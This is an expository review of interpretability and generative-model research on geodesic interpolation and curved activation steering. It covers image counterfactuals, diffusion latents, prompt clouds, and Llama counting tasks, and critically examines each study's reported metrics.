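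Pixel distance favours adversarial examples because it assigns small lengths to faint, widespread changes. In a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, changing every value by one level out of 255 is invisible and has a length of 443. Changing the values in a patch of 32 by 32 pixels by 50 levels, perhaps enough to reshape an ear, has a length of 2,771. A search for the smallest change will therefore reach the invisible one first.

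Features from an ordinary classifier aren't much better. Such networks respond strongly to faint patterns that people can't see, so distance between features mixes visible and invisible changes. The shortest path may include a visible flaw, such as a fade, if that reduces the invisible changes. A flexible generator can also produce pictures that are close to the original under this distance and that the classifier labels as dogs, though they don't look like dogs.

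Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, take features from a robust network instead. This is a network whose training pictures include small alterations designed to fool it, so it learns to ignore them. Their metric adds up pullbacks from several depths of the network,

$$G_R(x) = \sum_k \frac{1}{N_k}\, J_k(x)^\top J_k(x),$$

where $J_k$ is the Jacobian of layer $k$ and $N_k$ is the number of values in that layer. They then pull this metric back through StyleGAN2, a generator that turns a latent code into a realistic photograph.

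If the robust features ignore an adversarial direction, the formula gives a step in that direction almost no length, as with the silent directions of an output metric. Zaher and colleagues claim the opposite, that the metric makes such steps long. The metric more likely helps because length now measures mostly visible change, so the shortest path is unlikely to include a visible detour. In the paper's example pictures, paths under the robust metric went from one animal to another without the blends and fades that appeared under the other metrics.

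Their search method probably does more to prevent adversarial endpoints. To explain why a classifier labels a picture as a cat, they start with a path from that picture to an arbitrary real dog and minimise its energy for 200 steps with both ends fixed. They then let the dog end move, add the classifier's loss there, and continue for 300 steps. Every 50 steps, they shorten the path to end at the point nearest the cat that is already classified as a dog. The endpoint therefore starts at a real dog and moves towards the cat, whereas earlier methods start with the cat and alter it until the classification changes.

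They compared the method with four earlier ones on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals:

| What guides the search | Pixel distance from original | Robust-feature distance from original | Robust FID | Semantic margin | Classifier changes its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel distance | 0.73 | 2.70 | 50.1 | −0.48 | 98% |
| Classifier's loss only | 1.49 | 2.90 | 46.7 | −0.14 | 92% |
| Pullback of pixel distance | 1.32 | 1.85 | 37.8 | 0.03 | 96% |
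| Pullback of ordinary classifier features | 1.45 | 1.75 | 28.3 | 0.05 | 94% |
| Pullback of robust features, with the new search | 1.14 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 0.74 | 95% |

FID (Fréchet inception distance) compares the statistics of two sets of pictures in a network's feature space, and a lower value means the sets are more alike. Robust FID does the same with a robust network. The semantic margin is positive when a new picture is closer to real examples of the target class than to other pictures. The method that penalises pixel distance changed the classifier's answer most often and stayed closest in pixels, but its pictures had the worst margin. Changing the classifier's answer is therefore poor evidence that a counterfactual shows a real dog.

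Zaher and colleagues scored the pictures with a different robust network from the one that defines their metric. This makes the comparison fairer, though two robust networks probably share many biases. They also started the search from 15 different target pictures for each input. When cats were turned into dogs, the 15 results differed from one another only about a fifth as much as random dog pictures do, so the choice of target dog has little effect.

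The endpoint shows what would have to change for the classifier to label the image "dog". The intermediate images are weaker evidence about the classifier because its loss acts only on the endpoint. The rest of the path depends on the generator and on the robust network's distances.

### Paths through likely pictures

Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise in many small steps. To do this they learn the score $\nabla\log p$, the direction in which a noisy picture becomes more probable fastest. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, use it with the density metric $G = p^{-2}I$, under which the length of a step is inversely proportional to the density. A geodesic with constant speed then satisfies

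$$\ddot\pi + \|\dot\pi\|^2\,(I - vv^\top)\,\nabla\log p(\pi) = 0,$$

where $v$ is the unit vector in the direction of motion. The equation contains the score but not the density itself, so a trained diffusion model supplies everything it needs. The metric is also much steeper than the density metric of Wurgaft and colleagues: a millionfold fall in density makes a step a million times as long, not 1,000 times.

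One method computes these paths in the 16,384-dimensional latent space of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. The model estimates the score poorly in regions with few training examples, so the method first adds noise to both pictures, which spreads the data into those regions. It then removes the noise from the finished path. Noisy latents lie close to a sphere, so the solver starts from a great-circle arc and returns the waypoints to the sphere after every update.

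Yu, Singh and colleagues used the metric to test whether ordinary videos follow geodesics. They rendered 40 clips in which one thing changes, such as the position of a cube or the angle of the camera, and measured the gradient of the path length. This gradient is zero everywhere on a geodesic. In units of $10^{-5}$, it averaged 1.86 for the videos, 1.63 after optimisation, and between 1.89 and 2.24 after they bent the paths by increasing amounts. They conclude that many of the videos are approximately geodesics, but the results support only the weaker claim that the videos are closer to geodesics than their bent versions are. Even the optimised paths had a gradient far from zero, so either the solver stopped early or the estimated score is too noisy for this test.

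Their results for interpolation are mixed as well. On pairs of animals and pairs of faces, optimising the path made the steps between neighbouring pictures more even, cutting their variation from 0.032 to 0.016, and slightly raised an image-quality score. But it also increased the total perceptual change along the path from 0.874 to 0.960 and worsened the FID from 24.7 to 33.9. The same pattern appeared in two other collections. They warn that FID is unreliable for such small sets, but these results don't suggest that the geodesic is clearly better than the great circle used as the starting path. The solver also performed poorly on large camera movements, where they suspect it got stuck near the initial path.

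One possible reason is that the most probable pictures under a diffusion model are often over-smoothed, while less probable ones have richer textures, according to evidence cited in *Be Tangential to Manifold* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025). A density geodesic between two detailed pictures may therefore pass through smoother ones. The paper instead pulls back Euclidean distance through the score, which gives the metric $G = J_s^\top J_s$, where $J_s$ is the score's Jacobian.

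For example, suppose that pictures lie near a straight line, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ across it and even density along it. At a distance $y$ from the line, the score is $-y/\sigma^2$ across the line and zero along it. Under Saito and Matsubara's metric, a step has length only if it changes the score, so steps along the line have no length. Between two pictures at the same distance $y$, a density geodesic bends towards the line and back, whereas the shortest path under their metric stays at distance $y$, where the probability is constant. They report that their metric gave more natural interpolations than earlier methods on photographs and video frames.

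Rygaard, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Likely Interpolants of Generative Models*, keep the distance and the density separate. They minimise

$$\sum_k \Big[\Delta_k^\top G(x_k)\,\Delta_k - \lambda\log p(x_k)\Big],$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the step from waypoint $x_k$ to the next, with an extended version of GEORCE. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the waypoints in likelier regions but makes the transitions less smooth. The added term also changes the pace. If $G$ is the identity, the path moves fastest where the density is lowest, since that reduces the time it spends there. Waypoints are therefore furthest apart in the least likely regions, and a row of pictures taken from them underrepresents the part of the path that most needs checking.

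Their most striking example is a path from a scan of a healthy brain to a scan of one with Alzheimer's disease. On OASIS-3, a collection of brain scans, their method had an FID of 66.5, compared with 69.0 for spherical interpolation and 85.9 for a straight line. Its average log-likelihood was 28.41, almost the same as for spherical interpolation (28.46). These scores measure whether the pictures look like plausible scans, but do not test whether the pictures along a path match the stages of the disease in any patient. OASIS-3 follows people over time, so comparing a path with a patient's later scans would be a much better test of this.

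### Prompts as clouds of points

With a text-to-image model, one can interpolate between prompts instead of pictures. Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses a text encoder called CLIP to turn each prompt into a matrix whose 77 rows are vectors of 768 numbers. The obvious way to interpolate is to move each row of one prompt's matrix towards the same row of the other's.

Karris, Durell and colleagues (2026), in *Which Way from B to A*, point out that the order of the rows makes no difference to the image generator. Each part of the picture takes a weighted average over the rows, and an average does not depend on the order of its terms. (Word order in the prompt still matters, because CLIP has already worked it into the vectors.) They therefore treat a prompt as a cloud of 77 points. The distance between two clouds is

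$$W_2 = \min_\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{77}\|x_i - y_{\sigma(i)}\|^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma$ ranges over all ways of pairing the points. Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem. The geodesic then moves every point along a straight line to its partner.

An example with two points per prompt, all on a line, shows why the pairing matters. Suppose the rows of one prompt are 0 and 10, and the rows of the other are 9 and 1. Pairing them in row order gives a squared distance of 81 + 81 = 162, and the halfway points are 4.5 and 5.5, far from any point in either prompt. The best pairing matches 0 with 1 and 10 with 9, which gives a squared distance of 2 and halfway points of 0.5 and 9.5.

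To check whether the cloud is the better description, Karris and colleagues held the initial noise fixed and generated pictures along paths that used the optimal transport pairing, the row-order pairing or a random one. They measured the perceptual change between neighbouring pictures and found that optimal transport gave smoother sequences. This is good evidence about how the generator uses a prompt, but weaker evidence that the intermediate clouds mean anything, since nothing keeps them close to the embeddings of real prompts.

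### Steering along a learned curve

Intermediate states are easier to study in image models because researchers can often prompt for them. Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, prompted FLUX.1, a text-to-image model, for five levels of each of ten concepts. For hair, the levels were straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily. They kept the initial noise and the rest of the prompt the same, and recorded what one influential layer added to the activation of each patch of the picture.

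The three middle levels lay off the straight line between the first and the last. On a scale from 0 (displacement to the level is entirely along the line) to 1 (displacement is perpendicular to it), every middle level scored above 0.4 and most scored above 0.7. Steering along the line left the hair straight for most of the way, then suddenly curled it.

Their method, KANSteer, learns a curve $\gamma(z)$ in activation space and an encoder $e(x)$ that assigns each activation $x$ a position on it. Training makes differences along the curve match the observed differences between levels,

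$$\sum_{i<j}\big\|\gamma(e(x_j)) - \gamma(e(x_i)) - (x_j - x_i)\big\|^2,$$

with a penalty if the positions come out in the wrong order. To steer by an amount $\alpha$, one adds

$$\nu_\alpha(x) = \gamma(e(x)+\alpha) - \gamma(e(x)).$$

The rule moves the activation by the same displacement as a point on the curve without placing it on the curve, so the rest of the picture's content can remain. Unlike a spline through centroids, it therefore also works for activations off the curve.

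A fixed steering vector is the special case in which the curve is straight. If $\gamma(z) = c + zw$, then

$$\nu_\alpha(x) = \big[c + (e(x)+\alpha)w\big] - \big[c + e(x)w\big] = \alpha w,$$

and the starting position drops out. On a bent curve it doesn't. With $\gamma(z) = (z, z^2)$, for example, steering by $\alpha = 1$ adds (1, 1) at position 0 but (1, 3) at position 1.

Butt and colleagues fitted the curve once, on pictures that FLUX.1-schnell generated in a single step, and reused it in other settings. They compared it with a fixed direction fitted to the same examples. In the table, FID compares the steered pictures with pictures generated by prompting directly for each level, and the direction score measures whether steering changes a picture in the way the text describes.

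| Setting | FID, fixed direction | FID, curve | Direction score, fixed direction | Direction score, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 47.9 | 28.6 | 0.108 | 0.170 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 38.2 | 28.3 | 0.086 | 0.149 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 46.7 | 33.8 | 0.053 | 0.110 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted on the first three levels only | 89.1 | 61.7 | 0.050 | 0.110 |

The curve does clearly better on average, but results vary by concept. For a tree changing with the seasons, the fixed direction had better direction scores for summer and autumn in the one-step setting. The curve also left 47% of the variation in the activation differences unexplained, though this was less than the line's 62%.

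A person can read off the position $e(x)$, which shows, for instance, how curly the hair is in the picture the model is generating. This reading is easier to check than most because there are prompted pictures for the middle levels. But five levels cannot show what happens between them, and a smooth curve can be drawn through any five points in order.

The test with only three levels is more demanding because the curve had to predict the other two. Butt and colleagues take its success as a sign that the curve captures a continuous structure. However, each coordinate of $\gamma$ is a flexible spline plus a multiple of one fixed function, and only the fixed function remains outside the fitted range. There, the coordinates change in constant proportion, so the path continues in a straight line. The result shows that the curve ends in a better direction than a single line gives, but not that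 the model's own path keeps bending.

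## Do curved paths change a language model's answers more smoothly than straight ones?

A language model outputs probabilities rather than images, so evaluating a path means comparing the probabilities along it with those the model gives without steering. Wurgaft and colleagues centered their May 2026 study on this comparison. They fitted one curve to a model's activations and another to its outputs, steered along the activation curve, and measured how closely the resulting outputs followed the output curve.

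### Four counting tasks

The model was Llama 3.1 8B, and every question had a short answer that could be found by counting. In two of the four tasks, the model had to name the day or month that comes one to seven steps after a given one. In the third, it had to name the letter one or two places after a given letter. In the fourth, it was given Alice's age and had to work out the age of Bob, who is one to ten years older.

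Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the residual stream at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. They chose a late layer so that the concept's geometry would already be fully formed. They kept 64 principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most, and drew a spline through the centroids. For letters and ages, a centroid's position along the spline is its place in the sequence. For weekdays and months, they computed the position from the activations, as the centroid's angle in the plane of the first two components. Some centroids are averages of very few prompts, only two for each letter.

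The second curve describes the model's unsteered outputs. For each prompt, the researchers added up the probabilities of the different spellings of each answer, such as "Monday" and "monday", and assigned the remaining probability to a class called "other". They averaged these distributions for each answer and took square roots, which puts the averages on the sphere associated with the Hellinger distance. Because an ordinary spline would leave that sphere between the points, they mapped the points onto a flat space that touches the sphere, drew the spline there, and mapped it back. For weekdays the result is a rough ring, like the activation curve. Goodfire explains that when the model answers "Monday", it gives Sunday and Tuesday more probability than Thursday.

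### Distances along the two curves

If the two curves describe the same structure, answers that are far apart on one should be far apart on the other. Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance along each curve between pairs of points and correlated the two sets of distances. They then repeated the comparison, replacing distances along the activation curve with straight-line distances between activations.

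| Concept | Answers | Prompts | Correlation with output curve: along activation curve | Correlation with output curve: straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 7 | 49 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 12 | 84 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters (C to Z) | 24 | 48 | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages (10 to 100) | 91 | 909 | 0.999 | 0.36 |

They conclude that the two curves are approximately isometric, meaning that distances on one match distances on the other up to a constant factor.

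The near-perfect correlations for letters and ages come mostly from the shared order of the values on the two curves, and only slightly from a match between individual gaps. Because the order is the same, the distance from 20 to 60 has to be larger than the distance from 30 to 40 on both curves. If the 90 gaps between neighbouring ages varied at random and independently on the two curves, with a standard deviation of half their mean, the two lists of distances would still correlate at about 0.99.

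Comparing both straight-line distances and curve lengths in activation space with lengths along the output curve favours the activation curve. Lengths along a curve keep adding up, while straight-line distances level off once the curve has bent a few times. They level off in output space too, where two distributions with no answer in common are at Hellinger distance 1 whether the ages are 20 and 30 or 20 and 90. A fairer test would also compare straight-line distances in activation space with straight-line distances in output space. The problem is small for a simple ring, since the two kinds of length correlate at about 0.98 on a perfect circle, and this may be why straight lines do best on weekdays.

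### From one answer to another

Wurgaft and colleagues steered the model by moving the last-token activation of each of 16 prompts along a path from one centroid to another. They chose the prompts at random from a task, regardless of their answers. At each of 50 waypoints, they averaged the model's output distributions over the prompts. They did this for all 42 ordered pairs of weekdays and for 50 random pairs in each of the other tasks.

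Along the curved path, the answers changed in order. Between Monday and Friday, for example, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight path, the probability tended to jump from the first value to the last, which Wurgaft and colleagues call "teleportation". Goodfire adds that some of the words predicted along the straight weekday path were not days.

A toy model shows how this can happen. The weekday centroids lie on a circle of radius 1. The rest of the network gives each day a logit (the number that softmax turns into a probability) equal to 10 times the activation's component in that day's direction. All other words together are treated as one word with a fixed logit of 5. At Monday's centroid, Monday has a logit of 10 and a probability of 95%.

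On the straight line from Monday to Thursday, Monday's logit falls steadily and drops below 5 at 26% of the way. Other words are then more likely than any day until 74% of the way, when Thursday's logit rises above 5. Halfway along the line, other words have 89% of the probability, and the most likely days, Tuesday and Wednesday, have logits of only 2. But halfway along the arc, Tuesday and Wednesday each have a logit of 9 and nearly half of the probability, and other words have less than 1%.

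The straight line fails in the toy model because it passes near the centre, where every day's logit is small. But the toy model consists of seven fixed directions, with nothing to represent a time between two days, and it should still give orderly answers along a curve. Such answers are therefore weak evidence that a network represents a continuum.

The path also may not need to be curved. A broken line could run straight from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday, then to Thursday. In the toy model, other words have only about 2% of the probability halfway between neighbouring days on this line. Any path through Tuesday's centroid should make the model answer "Tuesday" there. Comparing the curve with the broken line would separate the benefit of the curve's shape from that of passing through the centroids of the days in between.

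Wurgaft and colleagues also replaced the whole activation on the straight line, but only the 64 components on the curve, where they left the rest of each prompt's activation in place. For weekdays this difference should hardly matter, because 49 prompts can differ from their average in at most 48 directions, so 64 components capture all the differences between them. For ages, with 909 prompts, it could matter more. When Oozeer and colleagues later used the partial replacement for both paths, with many wordings of each question and an instruction-tuned version of the model, the spline and the straight line scored almost the same on naturalness.

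### The naturalness score

Wurgaft and colleagues wanted a number for how far the steered outputs stray from the model's own. Let $p(t)$ be the output distribution at position $t$ on the path, and let $q$ range over the points of the output curve. The naturalness score is

$$E_{BC} = \int_0^1 \min_q\Big(-\log\sum_i\sqrt{p_i(t)\,q_i}\Big)\,dt.$$

The expression in brackets is the Bhattacharyya distance, $-\log(1-d_H^2)$, where $d_H$ is the Hellinger distance. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. A low score means the outputs stay close to the curve throughout. In practice, the score is the sum of the distances at the 50 waypoints.

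| Concept | Score along the curve | Score along the straight line | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 2.7 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 2.6 |

The curve wins every time, and by a remarkably steady factor, with p-values below 0.001 throughout.

The scores are sums, so dividing them by 50 gives a waypoint's average distance from the model's usual outputs. For weekdays this is 0.007 on the curve and 0.019 on the straight line. If there were only two possible answers, 0.007 would be the distance between a 50% and a 62% chance of the first one, and 0.019 the distance between 50% and 69%. On average, neither weekday path takes the model far from its usual outputs, though the average includes waypoints near the ends, where both paths should do well. For ages, the average distances are much larger, equivalent to the distance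 between 50% and 89% on the curve and between 50% and more than 99% on the straight line, so even the curve produces outputs clearly unlike the model's usual ones.

"Natural" also has a narrow meaning here. The output curve includes only the averages for the seven days and the spline between them. If the model is certain of its answer at each centroid, a waypoint split evenly between Monday and Thursday is about 0.35 from the curve, which is more than the whole weekday curve accumulates over 50 waypoints. Yet a model could reasonably give that split for a prompt about an event that happens on Mondays and Thursdays. The score measures whether a path goes through the intermediate values in order, and it penalizes any other kind of transition. This is sensible for calendar arithmetic, but it favors the activation curve, which runs through the same ordered concepts as the output curve used as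 the standard.

### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues run the test in reverse with pullback steering, which searches for activations that produce a chosen path of outputs. The search doesn't use the activation curve, which avoids part of this problem. Its targets are 20 evenly spaced distributions along the output curve, for instance from Thursday to Sunday. The search starts from the straight line between the two centroids and moves ten control points, joined by a smooth path, within the first 32 of the 64 components. It minimises the squared Hellinger distance between the outputs and their targets, averaged over 16 prompts.

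The paths it found bent towards the activation curve. To measure this, they computed

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_t \|\pi(t) - \text{nearest point on the curve}\|^2}{\sum_t\|\pi(t)-\bar\pi\|^2},$$

where $\pi(t)$ is a point on the recovered path and $\bar\pi$ is the path's average. A path that lies exactly on the curve has an $R^2$ of 1. The recovered paths reached 0.77 for weekdays, 0.75 for months, 0.78 for letters and 0.47 for ages. For straight lines the values were 0.42, 0.32, 0.23 and 0.24.

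These numbers show a clear pull towards the curve, but not that the paths coincide. At 0.77, the typical distance from the curve is still 48% of the path's own spread, and at 0.47 it is 73%. The measure also covers only the directions in which the activation curve extends, so it does not detect detours in other directions.

Searching by outputs alone does not always find natural activations, either. For months, letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues added a small penalty on activations of unusual length, because the search could otherwise take a shortcut through very long ones. With that penalty in place, they take the agreement between the two curves as support for the claim that a metric based on the density of activations and one based on outputs give nearly the same paths. They see both curves as images of a single conceptual geometry.

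### An invented map

Activations and outputs might also match because both reflect the order of the days in the training text. To test the idea on a structure absent from the training text, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned ordinary nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the places on a 5×5 grid. The prompt was a 2,048-word random walk over the grid, from which the model had to infer which words could follow which. They fitted one surface through the 25 centroids and another through the 25 average outputs. They repeated the experiment with a 9×9 cylinder, on which one direction wraps around.

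Distances along the two surfaces correlated at 0.99 for both maps, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances on the grid and 0.81 on the cylinder. The activation surface for the grid bulged into roughly half a sphere, which they attribute to the walk visiting inner places more often than those at the edge. When they steered along one coordinate of the surface, the model's predictions moved smoothly in that direction across the map and hardly at all in the other. Steering along straight lines again made the predictions jump.

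This is some of the best evidence in the study because the nouns have no fixed order in ordinary text, so the model must have built the arrangement while it read the prompt. The evidence also shows that one can control two coordinates separately. But the researchers supplied the true coordinates of every place when they fitted the surfaces, so the high correlations are again partly due to the shared layout.

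A smaller experiment found a second coordinate in the weekday task itself. It used a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, with intervals of up to 20 days, and computed separate centroids for intervals of 1–5, 6–10, 11–15 and 16–20 days. The centroids formed a stack of four rings, roughly a curved cylinder. The model's answers are less certain for longer intervals. Steering around each of the first three rings kept the days in order, and the answers became less certain from one ring to the next. Changing the position along the cylinder might therefore be a way to control the model's confidence.

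### A car in a valley

The gap between curved and straight distances is widest in the small video network that predicts frames of a car in a valley. Lengths along its activation curve correlate with lengths along the output curve at 0.99, while straight-line distances correlate at only 0.06. The activation curve nearly closes on itself because the network gives similar activations to the car at the left-hand wall and at the goal on the right. The straight-line distance between two activations therefore barely reflects how far apart the two car positions are.

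The 0.99 is less informative. This network outputs pictures and gives no probabilities for positions, so Wurgaft and colleagues constructed some. They sorted the positions into bins, found a reference activation $\mu_b$ for each bin, and gave bin $b$ a probability proportional to

$$\exp(-\|v-\mu_b\|/0.5),$$

where $v$ is the current activation. Both curves then describe the same activations, and a close match between them is almost built in.

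The pictures are better evidence, because the network's decoder makes them without using these constructed probabilities. They show the car climbing smoothly on the curved path, but they blur on the straight one. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes another kind of failure. Some straight paths run into another part of the curve, and the car then appears at the position represented there. That picture can be perfectly sharp, so a path can pass a test of realism at every waypoint and still go through the wrong positions.

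The reverse test worked well in this network. Across 30 pairs of positions, the recovered paths were on average 0.29 from the activation curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines, and they were closer in every case. When the researchers instead targeted a direct fade from the first position to the second, the recovered path left the activation curve to match it. The search therefore finds natural activations when its target outputs are natural, but it doesn't show that only natural activations can produce a definite sequence of outputs.

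### How close to the answer is layer 28?

Goodfire calls the language-model results striking because the geometries of activations and outputs "need not align at all". That is true of an arbitrary layer, but alignment is less surprising at layer 28, where only about three layers remain between the steered activation and the probabilities. If those layers act roughly like the toy model, with one direction for each answer, a ring of activations will produce a ring of outputs, and a search that starts from the outputs will tend to recover the ring of activations.

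*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the steering work, provides direct evidence that the weekday ring at this position appears late. It traces how the same model answers such questions. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 + 8 = 14 at layer 18, and later layers turn 14 into February, so the model does not move around a ring of months. To check this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of an activation from a plain sum into a question about months, and the model then usually answered with the month that matched the sum.

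By the end of layer 18, they could change the answer almost every time by replacing a small part of the last token's activation with the same part from another prompt. Yet they could not reliably find a ring of answers at that token until layers 22 to 25. For several layers, the answer is present and affects the output without being arranged in a ring. Steering along the ring at layer 28 therefore shows how the model turns a finished answer into probabilities, but little about how it reached that answer. The smoothness may also depend on the layer, since Gupta and colleagues found a more step-like response when they steered around the weekday ring at layer 2.

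### Can a flexible curve explain anything?

Replacing directions with curves gives researchers more freedom, and with enough freedom they can find any pattern they like. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove a version of this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study a common test of whether a network implements an algorithm. Researchers choose a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, change the part of the activation that stands for one variable, and check whether the output changes as it would in the algorithm. A network can fail this test if the map has to be linear, but Sutter and colleagues show that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched to any algorithm. They also found maps that passed the test 100% of the time in untrained language models with random weights.

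Wurgaft and colleagues reply that the units of analysis should be coordinates on curves and surfaces fitted to naturally occurring activations. The fit limits the researcher's choices, which helps rule out such empty solutions.

This is a reasonable answer, because a spline through seven centroids is much less flexible than an arbitrary invertible map. Once the centroids and their positions are fixed, nothing is left to adjust, and nobody tunes the curve to make the steered outputs look good, so steering along it could have failed. But the curve is still a guess between the centroids, and with only seven weekdays, most of the curve lies between them.

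The order in which the curves connect the days is also a choice. If the curves in activation space and output space both connected the days in the same scrambled order, steering along the activation curve should still give the right day at each of the seven centroids, and each of those days would lie on the output curve. Only the points between centroids could show that the order was wrong. Scoring such scrambled curves would show how much of the good result depends on using calendar order.

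### Beyond days and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks are simple. In the language tasks, the steered concept is also the answer, so its structure shows directly in the next-token probabilities. A tendency to flatter the user or refuse a request doesn't correspond to a list of possible answers, and it appears over many sentences. They suggest treating such a tendency as a hidden variable that shapes the whole sequence of words, but they have not tested whether it has a usable curve. They also acknowledge that their splines depend on knowing in advance how a concept's values relate to one another.

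Another limit is that all their experiments manipulate the output directly. They consider it more interesting to steer an intermediate quantity, such as the shape an image model works out to estimate an object's weight. Feucht and colleagues steered such a quantity, the sum at layer 18. The model represents the sum by its position on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, much as the hands of a clock together give the time. The researchers found these circles using plain additions, then rotated them while the model answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", changing the sum from 7 to 6 should turn July into June. Across the tasks, the answers generally shifted to the intended value, but the researchers had to make the circles ten times larger than in the model's own activations. They suspect that later layers also rely on other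 information about the sum, which the rotation left unchanged.

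## Can the geometry be learned without labels or a known order?

To fit a spline, a researcher has to group the prompts by answer, join the centroids in some order and decide whether the curve closes. These choices are easy for weekdays. Wurgaft and colleagues read the order from the activations, and Gupta and colleagues found that the shortest of the 360 possible closed tours through the seven centroids follows calendar order. The choices are harder for a taxonomy, or for a schedule that only partly repeats, where nobody knows beforehand what shape to fit. In May 2026, Oozeer and colleagues tried to avoid them by learning a metric from the model's outputs.

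### Training an encoder on output distances

Oozeer and colleagues adapt the autoencoder of Sun and colleagues, replacing diffusion distances between data points with distances between the model's outputs. For each prompt $i$, they record the last token's activation $h_i$ at layer 28 and the model's probabilities for a short list of concept tokens, such as the seven weekday names. They group all other tokens into one extra class. The distance $d_{ij}$ between prompts $i$ and $j$ is the Hellinger distance between their output distributions.

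An encoder $\varphi$, which is a small neural network, turns the 4,096 numbers of an activation into a code with one number per possible answer: 7 for weekdays, 12 for months, 22 for letters and 91 for ages. It learns to make distances between codes match distances between outputs by minimising

$$\mathcal L_{\text{dist}} = \mathbb{E}_{i\neq j}\Big[\big(\|\varphi(h_i)-\varphi(h_j)\| - d_{ij}\big)^2\, e^{-0.1\,d_{ij}}\Big].$$

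A decoder $\psi$ learns to rebuild the activation from the code, with the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{recon}} = \mathbb{E}_i\,\|\psi(\varphi(h_i)) - h_i\|^2.$$

A third loss, $\mathcal L_{\text{pw}}$, uses the square roots of each prompt's output probabilities. The total loss is $50\,\mathcal L_{\text{dist}} + \mathcal L_{\text{recon}} + 10\,\mathcal L_{\text{pw}}$. After training, the encoder's Jacobian gives the metric $J_\varphi^\top J_\varphi + \epsilon I$, and a waypoint solver searches for the shortest path between two centroids.

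The exponential factor is meant to favour nearby pairs, as in the original autoencoder, but it has almost no effect here because Hellinger distances never exceed 1, which keeps the factor between 0.90 and 1. Errors in the distance between unrelated answers therefore count about as much in training as errors between neighbouring ones.

The order of the answers shows up only in the probability the model gives to answers other than its top one. If the model put all its probability on one answer for every prompt, any two prompts with different answers would be at distance 1, and Tuesday would be no closer to Monday than Thursday is. The encoder can learn that Tuesday is closer only if the model gives Tuesday some probability when the answer is Monday.

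The data are also less varied than the number of prompts suggests. The weekday task has 1,029 prompts and the other tasks have 1,100 each, but the weekday prompts are 49 questions in 21 wordings each. Of the weekday prompts, 823 went into training and 206 into validation. Since 823 isn't a multiple of 21, the split didn't keep all the wordings of each question together, so the validation set probably tests new wordings more than new questions.

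### What "label-free" means

Oozeer and colleagues call the method "schema-supervised, label-free". A researcher has to choose the list of tokens, whose length sets the size of the code, but doesn't have to label prompts by day, put the days in order or specify that the week repeats. Oozeer and colleagues expect a version using the whole vocabulary to behave similarly, but they haven't tested it.

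The model's outputs also provide much of the information that labels would. When the model is certain and correct, the distances between its outputs give the encoder only the information that labels would give, namely which prompts share an answer. Grouping prompts by the model's most likely answer would therefore produce nearly the same labels for a spline. The main advantage of learning from the distances is that the order of the answers and the shape of the curve don't have to be specified in advance.

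The experiments also use labels outside training. Each path runs between two labelled centroids, and the naturalness score compares the outputs with a curve through labelled output averages in their known order. Neither use of labels is essential to the method. The learned metric covers the whole activation space, so a path could start at any activation, including one off the spline.

### A check against the exact metric

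The encoder is a substitute that takes less compute than the exact output metric $J_F^\top J_F + \epsilon I$, where $F$ maps an activation to the square roots of the output probabilities. Oozeer and colleagues computed the exact metric for weekdays by differentiating through about the last three layers of the model. They used one fixed prompt for all pairs of days because these layers also attend to the rest of the prompt, which makes the exact metric depend on the wording. They then ran the same solver with the encoder's metric and with the exact one.

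Both versions had an average naturalness score of 0.0085 over the 21 pairs, and the most likely next token was a weekday at every waypoint in both. Corresponding waypoints differed by an average of 0.2% of the distance between the endpoints. The exact metric took about three minutes per pair and the encoder about 30 seconds.

Oozeer and colleagues conclude that the encoder is a sound substitute on weekdays. The agreement is less convincing than it looks because the solver starts both paths from the straight line, and if neither moved far from it, they would agree whatever the metrics were. The solver also holds the metric constant when it computes gradients, which can remove some of the bending. In silent directions, both metrics reduce to the $\epsilon I$ term, so they do little to make the paths differ there. The study compares the two paths with each other but not with the straight line,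 so the 0.2% could mean that the encoder learned the right metric or that the solver hardly used either metric.

Extending the check to months and ages would be feasible. The running time grows with the number of answers, so months should take about five minutes per pair, or four hours for the 50 pairs in the study. Ages should take about 35 minutes per pair, or 29 hours in total. Ages would be more informative, since the learned metric does worst on them.

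### Results on four tasks

Oozeer and colleagues compared the learned metric with a straight line and a labelled spline on the four counting tasks, again with 50 waypoints per path and 16 prompts. In the table, "arrival" means the last waypoint, where the straight line and the spline give the same results.

| Measure | Method | Weekdays | Months | Letters | Ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness score (lower is better) | Straight line | 0.1014 | 0.1116 | 0.0261 | 0.1882 |
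| | Spline | 0.1011 | 0.1152 | 0.0232 | 0.2076 |
| | Learned metric | 0.0085 | 0.0456 | 0.0352 | 0.5308 |
| Arrival: probability of the target | Line and spline | 4.9% | 12.8% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| | Learned metric | 20.2% | 46.7% | 7.4% | 78.5% |
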